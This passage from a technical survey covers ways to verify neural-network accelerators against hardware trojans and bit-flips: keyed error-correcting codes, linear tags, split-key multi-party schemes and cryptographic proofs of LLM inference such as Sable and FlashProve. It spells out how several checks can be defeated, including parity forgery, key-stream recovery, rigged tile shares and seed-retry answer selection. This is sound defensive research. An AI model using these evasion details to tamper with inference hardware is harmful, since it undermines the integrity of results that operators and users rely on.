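Both schemes keep their secrets in on-chip memory, which helps protect them from RowHammer but is a poor choice if the chip itself contains a trojan. The checksum comparison also needs protection. *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a weight checksum is part of the same program as the network, flipping one bit of the program's code can bypass it.

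### SANAI's hidden check bits

*SANAI* (Rahaman and colleagues, November 2026) repairs damaged weights instead of setting them to zero. It uses an error-correcting code, which computes check bits from a group of data bits and can repair a limited number of errors in those data and check bits, together called a codeword. *SANAI* first finds the layers where bit flips do the most harm, then protects the top few bits of their weights. It stores the check bits in the lowest bits of weights in less sensitive layers, so the model takes up no extra memory.

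The key scrambles the check bits, so someone with the wrong key reads only noise, and it also chooses which weights share a codeword. Without this keyed grouping, neighbouring weights share a codeword, and an attacker can overload it by flipping many bits in one place. If a model has 1,000 codewords that can each repair four errors, an attacker who knows the grouping needs only five flips to defeat one codeword. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that an attacker who doesn't know the grouping needs on the order of 400.

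One test of keyed grouping used 500 harmful bit flips in a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs. With neighbouring weights grouped together, 22 codewords had more errors than the code could repair, and accuracy fell to 10.1%. With keyed grouping, the same flips left no codeword with more than three errors, and accuracy was 94.9%. The key didn't help a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy stayed at 1.5% although the code repaired every codeword, because the unprotected 90% of weights also contained errors.

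For language models, Rahaman and colleagues use a stronger code. Each codeword covers the top four bits of 12 weights and can repair 12 errors. Flipping only the top bit of each weight can therefore never overload it, and the attacker has to flip a second bit in at least one weight. The results for Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model with a normal perplexity of 17.65, show how much the key adds:

| Defence | What the attacker knows | Errors | Perplexity after repair |
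|---|---|---|---|
| None | The weights | 26 | 11,935 |
| Code, neighbouring weights grouped | The layout | 650 | 37,635 |
| Code, keyed grouping | The code but not the key | up to 1,300 | 17.65 |
| Code, keyed grouping | The code and the key | 650 | 1,170 |

With neighbouring weights grouped, the attacker needed roughly 600 errors to match the damage of 26 flips in the undefended model, or 23 times as many. The code alone accounts for this increase, since the attacker knew the whole layout. Without the key, the attack failed completely at every budget tested. An attacker with the key could overload codewords again but did much less damage per error, probably because each codeword now contained fewer of the weights that matter most.

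The hardware checker is a simpler design that doesn't use keyed grouping, and the key protects it less. It reads weights in blocks of 16 consecutive weights as they move from memory to an accelerator with an 8×8 grid of multipliers. Each block holds 14 check bits in the lowest bits of its weights, and the checker unscrambles these check bits with a stream of key bits. The checker added 0.41% to the accelerator's logic area and 0.63% to its dynamic power, and caused no delay.

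With that overhead, it only raises an alarm. The accelerator keeps running, and software has to make the repair. A version that repaired weights in hardware would have needed a 140-kilobyte buffer, as large as the test network's entire weight file. When a block had more errors than the code could handle, that version repaired it incorrectly 47% of the time.

The hardware checker caught all 70,192 single-bit flips in the test, and it catches any combination of up to four flips in a block. Five or more can pass if they form a valid codeword, and the key doesn't prevent this. For example, with a single parity bit, the data 1, 0, 1 has parity 0, which a key bit of 1 scrambles to a stored value of 1. If an attacker flips the first data bit and the stored parity bit, the data becomes 0, 0, 1, which has parity 1, and the stored 0 unscrambles to 1. The two match, so the check passes without the attacker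 needing to know the key bit. In the same way, a trojan in the memory path can flip any weight bit undetected by also flipping the check bits that depend on it.

The key stream is also weak. Rahaman and colleagues note that anyone who observes about 40 of its bits can predict the rest, and that a proper cipher would fix this but take more chip area. They expect that attackers won't have the values needed to recover those bits. In the main design, however, an attacker who can read the stored weights can compute the unscrambled check bits and compare them with the stored ones. Doing this for three blocks would reveal 42 bits of the stream.

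A trojan can also alter the weights after they have passed the check. The checker monitors the wires between the weight memory and the multipliers, so it can't detect changes made beyond that point. The trojan that Warnecke and colleagues placed in a loading circuit could be on either side of such a checker, depending on the layout. No check on stored weights detects errors in the multiplication itself.

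### A tag that follows the arithmetic

An ordinary cryptographic hash cannot protect a matrix product while it is being computed. Hash functions are designed to scramble any relation between their inputs, so knowing the hashes of A and B doesn't help in working out the hash of AB. A checker would have to compute the product itself to find its expected hash. A hash can show that a result has not changed since the checker received it, but not that the result was correct.

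A linear authentication tag preserves linear relations between values, which a hash destroys. The checker draws a secret number α from a finite field and gives each value x the tag αx. The tags of x and y add up to α(x + y), which is the correct tag for their sum. Multiplying x and its tag by a known number w gives wx and its correct tag, αwx. A matrix product with known weights uses only these two operations, so an accelerator that multiplies both the activations and their tags by the weights should return correctly tagged results.

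Take the second row of the earlier example, with activations 3, 1, 2, arithmetic modulo 31 and α = 12:

```
                         values         tags

activations              3   1   2      5  12  24
correct product         15   5  13     25  29   1
value changed           15   5  29     25  29   1
value and tag changed   15   5  29     25  29   7
```

The checker multiplies each returned value by 12. The correct value, 13, gives 156, or 1 modulo 31, which matches the tag. The wrong value, 29, gives 7, so the third line fails. To get the wrong value past the check, the attacker has to add 12·16 = 192, or 6 modulo 31, to the tag, as in the last line. In general, an attacker who adds δ to a value and ε to its tag passes only if ε = αδ. For any nonzero δ, exactly one α satisfies this, so an attacker who cannot see the data or α succeeds with probability 1/p.

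However, a trojan in the multiplier can read the data. If it reads the activation 3 and its tag 5, it can divide 5 by 3 modulo 31 to get the secret, α = 12. It may not even need α. Doubling a value and its tag, or swapping two values along with their tags, passes the check for any α, as with rows and their carried sums.

Replaced weights also pass the check. With the earlier change to the middle row of B, the accelerator returns 15, 10, 8 with tags 25, 27, 3, which are the correct tags for those wrong values.

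Adding a secret random number β to each tag fixes these problems. The tag αx + β reveals nothing about α, because every α is possible for some β. For a whole row of activations, the checker expects the tags of the product to equal αc + βB, where c is the returned row and β is the row of random numbers added to the tags. It computes βB from trusted weights, so the check also catches replaced weights, except with probability 1/p. But each β can be used only once, because two tags with the same β differ by α times the difference of their values, which reveals α. The checker must therefore prepare a new vector-matrix product βB for every row of activations.

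Tags are a poor choice for someone who has a trusted checker and wants to test an accelerator's products, because the accelerator does all its multiplications twice and preparing βB takes the checker as much work as computing the row itself. A secret check vector gives similar protection without this extra work. Tags are more useful when no single machine is allowed to see the data.

### Splitting the key

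Cryptographers have long used linear tags in secure multi-party computation, where several parties calculate with data that none of them can read. In SPDZ, a well-known protocol, each party holds a random-looking share of every value, every tag and the key α. The shares of each number add up to that number, but the parties can reconstruct α only if they all cooperate. A party can still add an error to its share of a value, but without α it doesn't know how to change the tag to match.

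Additions and multiplications by known numbers need no communication, because each party can do them on its own shares. Multiplying two hidden values x and y is harder, since their tags multiply to α²xy instead of αxy. The parties therefore prepare tagged random numbers u, v and uv in advance. They reveal x − u and y − v, which give nothing away because u and v are random, and use the identity

xy = uv + (x − u)v + (y − v)u + (x − u)(y − v).

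Each hidden number on the right is now multiplied only by a revealed one, so the tags stay correct.

In their two-server design, Xue and colleagues give every value three SPDZ-style tags, each with its own key, so each server stores 32 bytes per number instead of 8. The untrusted GPU computes the linear layers on the value and its three tags. The trusted module beside it has no command for tagging a number that the host supplies, because a hostile host could use one to get a valid tag for a wrong value.

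With one tag, a false batch of results would pass with a probability of about 2⁻⁶⁰. Over 2³² false batches, the chance that at least one passes is about 2⁻²⁸, or 1 in 270 million. Three tags reduce that chance to about 2⁻¹⁴⁸.

According to their performance model, protection against hostile servers makes inference 2.5 to 3.5 times slower than in a design that trusts the servers to follow the protocol. For BERT-Base, a text-processing network, the time rises from 1.42 to 3.83 seconds. Most of the increase comes from doing four times as much linear algebra. An unprotected GPU working on unhidden data would be faster than either design, so these ratios understate the slowdown for an operator who cares only about correct results.

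*CAPA* (Reparaz, De Meyer and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to a single chip. It was designed for encryption circuits that an attacker might probe or disturb with a laser. It divides the chip into tiles, each with its own random number generator and control logic, and gives every tile one share of each value, tag and key. An attacker who controls all but one of the tiles still cannot calculate α. Each tile also keeps its own record of whether to stop, so there is no single alarm wire to attack.

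Each hidden multiplication uses up two sets of prepared random numbers, because the chip sacrifices one set to test the other. The prototypes were proofs of concept with too much overhead for practical use.

*M&M* (De Meyer, Arribas and colleagues, 2019) describes a more efficient way to multiply, in which the product of the two tags is multiplied by 1/α to turn α²xy into αxy. In the example with α = 12, the values 3 and 5 have tags 5 and 29, whose product is 21 modulo 31. Since 1/12 is 13 modulo 31, the corrected tag is 21·13 = 25, the right tag for 15. The correction adds a clock cycle to the one needed to multiply the values, so multiplying the tags takes two.

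Their circuit for the AES cipher took up 2.53 times the area of one that protects only against attackers who read secrets from a chip's power use or radio emissions. That baseline already splits its data into shares, so the increase over an ordinary AES circuit is larger. Their circuit uses any mismatch in the tags to randomise its output instead of relying only on a comparison, so an attacker who blocks an alarm signal would still get a useless result.

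Nobody appears to have built a neural-network accelerator this way. With known weights, an accelerator could avoid the difficult multiplications, but two tiles would each have to process a share of the values and a share of the tags, which would require four matrix products instead of one.

### Fresh randomness instead of a stored key

Algebraic manipulation detection codes, which Ronald Cramer and colleagues introduced in 2008, need no stored key. The simplest one draws a new random number r for each value s and stores the three numbers s, r and sr. Anyone can check them by multiplying the first two and comparing the result with the third.

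Suppose s = 13 and r = 6. The code stores s, r and their product modulo 31, which are 13, 6 and 16. To change the 13 to 29 without changing r, an attacker has to add 16·6 = 96, which is 3 modulo 31, to the product. An attacker who knows s but not r has one chance in 31 of choosing the right amount. Changing r as well doesn't help. If the attacker adds a, b and c to the three numbers, the check passes only when ar = c − sb − ab modulo 31, and for any nonzero a this holds for just one r.

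The keyed checksum improves on the robust codes that Karpovsky describes, whose guarantee relies on the data being unpredictable. Its own guarantee holds even if the attacker knows or chooses the data, because the randomness comes from the key r.

Longer messages can share one r. For d values, the code stores r and the sum

s₁r + s₂r² + … + s_d rᵈ + rᵈ⁺².

The extra power stops an attacker from shifting r and adjusting the values to compensate. A manipulation then passes with probability at most (d + 1)/p. For 4,096 values in a 31-bit field, this bound is about 1 in 524,000, and the scheme adds only two numbers.

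**The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot see the codeword** before choosing the change. This is plausible for an attacker who disturbs a memory chip from outside but cannot read it, or who alters one share of hidden data. But a trojan in the datapath can read r on the wires and calculate a change that will pass the check. If it can overwrite all three numbers, it doesn't need to read anything. For example, it can write 29, 1, 29, which always passes because 29·1 = 29. Without a key, the checker can't distinguish the trojan's codeword from a genuine one.

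Matrix multiplication also doesn't preserve these codes. Adding two codewords gives s₁ + s₂, r₁ + r₂ and s₁r₁ + s₂r₂, and the last is generally not the product of the first two. If every value had the same r, the products would add correctly, but r would then be the α of a linear tag, and storing it next to the data would reveal it. The codes are therefore better suited to protecting results in storage or in transit than to checking a multiplier.

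### Keys inside the chip

A keyed scheme that runs entirely on the suspect chip must use its key on that chip, where a trojan could reach it. A trojan in the circuit that creates the tags can read α, and one in the on-chip memory can copy RADAR's signs or HASHTAG's stored hashes. Rahaman and colleagues set their secret seed with fuses on the chip and assume that the attacker cannot read it. But a factory that makes the fuse-reading circuit could connect a trojan to the same wires.

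Frequent key changes limit the value of a stolen key. De Meyer and colleagues require a new α for every encryption and point out that with a fixed α, the tags would amount to an ordinary error-detecting code. But a new key doesn't help if the trojan obtains it during the operation the key protects. Like a secret check vector, the key is safest on separate hardware.

Splitting the key among tiles on the chip is an alternative only if at least one tile is free of trojans. CAPA was designed to stop attackers who can reach a limited number of tiles at a time. But a factory can put the same trojan in every tile, and the copies could exchange their shares of α over the wires the tiles already use to communicate.

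Even one compromised tile could defeat the check if it sees the other tiles' results before sending its own. To check a revealed value, each tile multiplies it by its share of α, subtracts its share of the tag and sends the result to the others. The check passes if the results add up to zero, so the compromised tile can choose its own to make the total zero, whatever errors it has introduced. SPDZ prevents this by having every party commit to its result before anyone reveals theirs. CAPA omits this step on the grounds that an attacker cannot read a signal and inject a matching fault within the same clock cycle. That is reasonable for an attacker aiming a laser, but a trojan wired into the tile's output might be fast enough.

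## Proofs that work without a hidden vector

Once C can no longer change, a fresh random check vector doesn't need to be secret. Cryptographic proofs extend this idea to a whole network. The prover, the machine doing the computation, commits to the weights, the intermediate values and the result before it learns the challenge, so the challenge can be public.

A commitment is a short value that binds the prover to a large amount of data. The usual tool is a Merkle tree. The prover hashes the data in small pieces, hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. To reveal a piece later, the prover sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, and the checker recomputes the root. Changing the piece without changing the root would require two inputs with the same hash, which nobody can find for a good hash function.

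The prover can even derive the challenge itself by hashing everything it has sent so far, a method named after Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir. If it changes any committed value, the challenge changes too. This saves many exchanges with the verifier, since a proof in the Sable system uses about half a million challenges. But a cheating prover can now try false results in private until the hash gives a challenge that lets one pass. As Solberg explains, Q attempts can multiply the soundness error by Q, so hashed challenges need a far smaller error than live ones.

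### Sum-check on one matrix product

To check C = AB, the checker could draw random weights for the rows and columns and compare a weighted sum of all C's entries with the same sum computed from A and B. Computing the second sum requires reading both matrices. The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced in the early 1990s, has the prover do that work in a way the checker can test.

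Take the 3×3 example again, padded with zeros to 4×4, with arithmetic modulo 31. The checker draws two random numbers x and y for the rows and expands them into four weights: (1 − x)(1 − y), x(1 − y), (1 − x)y and xy. With x = 3 and y = 2, these are 2, −3, −4 and 6. It does the same for the columns, and the numbers 2 and 3 give the weights 2, −4, −3 and 6. Let a be the weighted sum of the rows of A, and b the weighted sum of the columns of B:

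```
all values modulo 31

a                               24  28   9   0
b                               22  27   1   0
a·b                             22
weighted sum, correct product   22
weighted sum, wrong product     23
```

The wrong product is the one with a rectangle of errors that passed all six classical sums.

The prover now has to show that a·b equals the weighted sum of the committed C. It groups the entries of a into neighbouring pairs and replaces each pair with (1 − t) times the first entry plus t times the second. It does the same with b, then multiplies the matching results and adds up the products to get a quadratic polynomial g(t). Since g(0) sums the products of the first entries in each pair and g(1) sums the products of the second entries, g(0) + g(1) must equal a·b.

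The prover sends g(0), g(1) and g(2), which determine the whole quadratic. The checker tests whether g(0) + g(1) equals the current claim, then draws a random t and computes g(t), which becomes the claim for the next round. Both vectors are now half as long.

| | Prover sends | Test | Random t | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 10, 12, 10 | 10 + 12 = 22 | 5 | 11 |
| Round 2 | 22, 20, 25 | 22 + 20 = 11 | 3 | 6 |
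| End | 21 for A, 18 for B | 21 · 18 = 6 | | |

The final 21 is a random weighted sum of all the entries of A, and the 18 is a random weighted sum of all the entries of B. The prover must show that both sums agree with its commitments.

A prover with the wrong product has to start from 23, so it might send 11, 12, 10. These values define a different quadratic from the true one, and two different quadratics agree for at most two values of t, here 1 and 2. With t = 5, the next claim is 17 instead of 11, and the prover has to lie again. Unless the random t in some round is a value where the false and true quadratics agree, the prover ends with a false claim about two numbers that the commitments have already fixed.

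For 4096×4096 matrices, the random row and column weights hide a nonzero error with probability at most 24/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. Each of the twelve rounds adds at most 2/|F|, so the soundness error is at most 48/|F|, or about 1 in 45 million in a 31-bit field. That could be enough when a trusted checker draws the challenges live. If the challenges come from a hash, however, a cheating prover can keep retrying, and a GPU can try 45 million hashes very quickly. Sable keeps its data in a 31-bit field but draws these challenges from an extension with about 2¹²⁴ elements. Solberg puts the soundness error of the whole proof at 2⁻¹⁰³, which includes the work of a puzzle that the prover must solve for each attempt.

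The checker receives 36 numbers and does a few hundred multiplications, compared with 50 million for a Freivalds check on the same matrices. The prover's extra work is also small. Forming a and b takes about 34 million multiplications, or 0.05% of the number needed to compute the product.

Opening the commitments takes more work, because the checker needs a weighted sum of millions of committed numbers and a plain Merkle tree reveals only individual pieces. Sable first expands the data with an error-correcting code, which spreads out errors as Maverick's code does. The prover then repeatedly folds the encoded data in half, using random numbers as in sum-check, and commits to each shorter version. The checker tests the folds at random positions, 153 for each column of weights. A prover that folds the wrong data has to make errors at many positions, so a modest number of tests is very likely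 to find one.

### From one product to a whole network

Nonlinear steps such as ReLU need a different method. A public table lists every permitted input-output pair, and the prover has to show that every pair it used is in the table. The prover compresses each pair into one number v with a random multiplier, then adds up 1/(Z − v) over all the pairs for a random Z. The checker compares this total with the same sum over the table's rows, counting each row as many times as the prover says it was used. A pair that isn't in the table adds a term that no row can match.

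Finite fields leave a gap here too, because in a field with p elements, p copies of the same forbidden pair add up to p/(Z − v), which is zero. A proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B makes about 108 billion lookups, far more than the 2 billion elements of Sable's field, so Solberg splits them into 103 groups, each with fewer than p lookups. Every other equation in the proof also has bounds that keep both sides below p.

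The prover links the steps by working backwards from the output tokens to the prompt. It reduces each claim about a layer's result to claims about that layer's inputs and weights, then carries the claims about the inputs to the previous layer. The statement being proved includes the prompt and the output.

A checksum tests one matrix product, while a proof like this covers the whole computation from prompt to reply. If a trojan swaps weights on their way into the buffer, as Warnecke's did, the result no longer matches the committed weights, even if the trojan keeps every row sum the same. An altered activation function fails the lookup, and a raised score fails because the committed weights don't produce it. A trojan in the memory controller that changes one layer's output before the next layer reads it breaks the proof's link between the two layers. Nobody appears to have tested these trojans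 against a proof system, but the soundness bound applies to any false statement, whatever caused it.

The guarantee depends on the commitment, so the commitment has to come from a trusted source. Solberg's checker takes the weight commitment and a fingerprint of all the tables from a public registry, and comes with a warning against accepting either from the server. If the weights are open, anyone can recompute both. The checker must also convert the text to tokens itself, since a hidden prefix would change the statement being proved. If the committed weights contain a backdoor, the proof confirms only that the machine ran the backdoored model correctly.

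### What a proof costs

Solberg ran Sable on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU with 96 GB of memory. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. FlashProve proves results of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

| System and model | GPU | Tokens covered | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
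|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40 s |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20 s |
| FlashProve, one request | H100 | 1,024 | 59 s | 18.8 MB | 21 s |
| FlashProve, batch of 24 | H100 | 24 × 1,024 | 221–226 s | 18.8 MB each | 21 s each |

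The checking times are for a single processor core or thread. Sable's proving times leave out the one-time commitment to the weights and about 24 minutes of compiling on each new type of machine. At a public rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the 92.5-second proof costs 6.4 cents.

Merbaum and colleagues cite 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove a single next token, while most coverage gives about 110 tokens per second. Both figures are right, but they describe different batch sizes. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the prover handles 17.41 tokens per second for a single request and 111.23 in batches of 24. At the single-request rate, 1,024 tokens take 58.8 seconds. At the batched rate, each request takes about 9 seconds of GPU time, but its proof is ready only when the whole batch finishes, nearly four minutes after it starts.

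These rates also count the tokens the model reads, which are mostly the prompt. Solberg points out that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token after its 1,024-token window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, and a reply that someone cut short passes as a valid shorter reply. Sable's proof covers every generated token, the sampling, and the rule for when to stop.

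A proof's relative overhead depends on the engine it is compared with. The 92.5 seconds is 50 times what Solberg's own integer engine takes for the same tokens, and about 90 times what a well-tuned engine using 8-bit floating point takes. The ratio to Solberg's engine falls to 41 for the 16,384-token sequence. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives FlashProve's overhead as 72 times the GPU time of a well-tuned 8-bit engine, or 94 times at the heaviest load. The two systems therefore have similar overheads, although FlashProve also hides the weights. Most of the overhead comes from committing to 117 billion numbers and proving 108 billion lookups, and little comes from the sum-checks on the matrix products.

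Proving times have fallen quickly. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also uses sum-check and lookups, and reports 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. The method proves all the generated tokens. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so these speeds are weak evidence of how fast the method would be on a model the size of Sable's.

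FlashProve comes with machine-checked proofs, written in the language Lean, that its protocol is sound. But Pogorelec notes that the system exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and that Anthropic does not promise that the three match. So a buyer still has to audit the code.

### Opening a few paths

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) avoids nearly all of this overhead by checking only a tiny part of the computation. The prover runs the network normally and commits to the value of every neuron. The checker picks a random output neuron, reads the values that feed into it, and recomputes its value with the committed weights. It then picks one of those inputs at random, checks that neuron the same way, and continues back to the input layer. Producing the proof takes milliseconds instead of minutes.

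The first idea was to check single neurons at random, but this failed because a substituted model often differed from the real one only in late layers, so a neuron from an early layer usually passed. A path through the network always includes the late layers and ends at an input that the prover can't change. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the path test always caught a model that behaved very differently from the promised one. It also caught several attempts to forge the intermediate values.

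Their formal guarantee covers only this kind of substitution, and a trojan can alter much less of the computation. Clements and Lao's trojan altered about two of the 5,880 neurons in one layer. Later neurons correctly process the altered values, so checking a path exposes the trojan only if the path includes one of those two neurons. If every neuron in the layer is equally likely to be on the path, about one path in 3,000 would expose the trojan, and catching it with 99% probability would take about 14,000 paths. Checking a few paths on each of many requests would eventually expose a trojan that acts all the time, but probably not one that acts once.

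*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which is unrelated to Anthropic's system despite the name, quantifies a similar gap. Its system lets the provider run the model in ordinary floating point and proves randomly chosen blocks of the computation. At the default settings, the proof may still pass when just under half of the computation is wrong. Lowering that threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the proving work about 6.6-fold. Even then, Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output tokens. These limits are reasonable for catching a company that saves money by running a cheaper model, since the savings require many wrong blocks, but a trojan's designer is not trying to save computation and may need only a few.

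### When the dishonest party is a chip

All these systems mainly target dishonest cloud providers, although Anthropic also mentions an attacker who tampers with the reply. The soundness of a full proof doesn't depend on who cheats or why. A trojan is also a weaker opponent than a company that controls all the software. If it changes a value during inference, the honest proving software gets equations that don't balance. Even the suspect accelerator can compute the proof, because further tampering has only a negligible chance of making a false statement pass. Unlike a Freivalds check, a full proof relies on a secure hash function, but a hidden circuit is unlikely to break one.

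Only the checker has to be trusted, and it needs neither the weights nor a fast link. For Qwen3-32B, Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is about 42 kilobytes per token, while Maverick's server sends 13.8 megabytes per generated token. The checker takes about 6.5 milliseconds per token, similar to Maverick's laptop client. Proofs therefore reduce the data sent over the link but require the accelerator to do about fifty times as much work. The verifiable ASICs described earlier involve a similar tradeoff.

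An operator that checks its own accelerators can skip some proof features that take a lot of computation, such as hiding the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct all the weights, which rules out Sable for a company that sells access to a secret model. The leak does no harm to an operator that already has the weights, as long as the proofs stay in-house.

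The operator must run the exact integer version of the network that the proof describes. FlashProve's integer version produces a different next token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. An operator that served the 16-bit model but proved the integer one would get failures even on healthy hardware.

An operator that owns even one trusted GPU can instead run the integer model again and compare the tokens, which takes about a fiftieth of the computation of a proof. Full proofs make the most sense when the operator can't trust any chip fast enough to run the model, or has to convince an outsider. Proving a random 1% of requests, chosen after the replies are fixed, would increase total computation by roughly half, but a trojan that corrupts a single reply would go undetected 99% of the time.

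**A trojan can still block service.** It can corrupt the result or the proof, leaving the operator without a valid proof. The operator can't tell from a failure which chip or step was at fault. A proof that fails only at its last test also takes as long to check as a valid one. Occasional failures may also happen without a trojan, because Sable's integer model is undefined on inputs that push a value out of range. The operator can check whether this is the cause by repeating the request on hardware from another source.

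When the model samples its words at random, retries can let an attacker choose the answer. Solberg warns that a server could refuse requests until it gets a random seed that produces the answer its operator prefers. A trojan could do the same by spoiling the proof of every answer except the ones its designer wants. If each retry used a new seed, the answer that finally passed would have a valid proof even though the trojan had selected it. Using the same seed for every retry prevents this, because the integer model then has only one correct answer.
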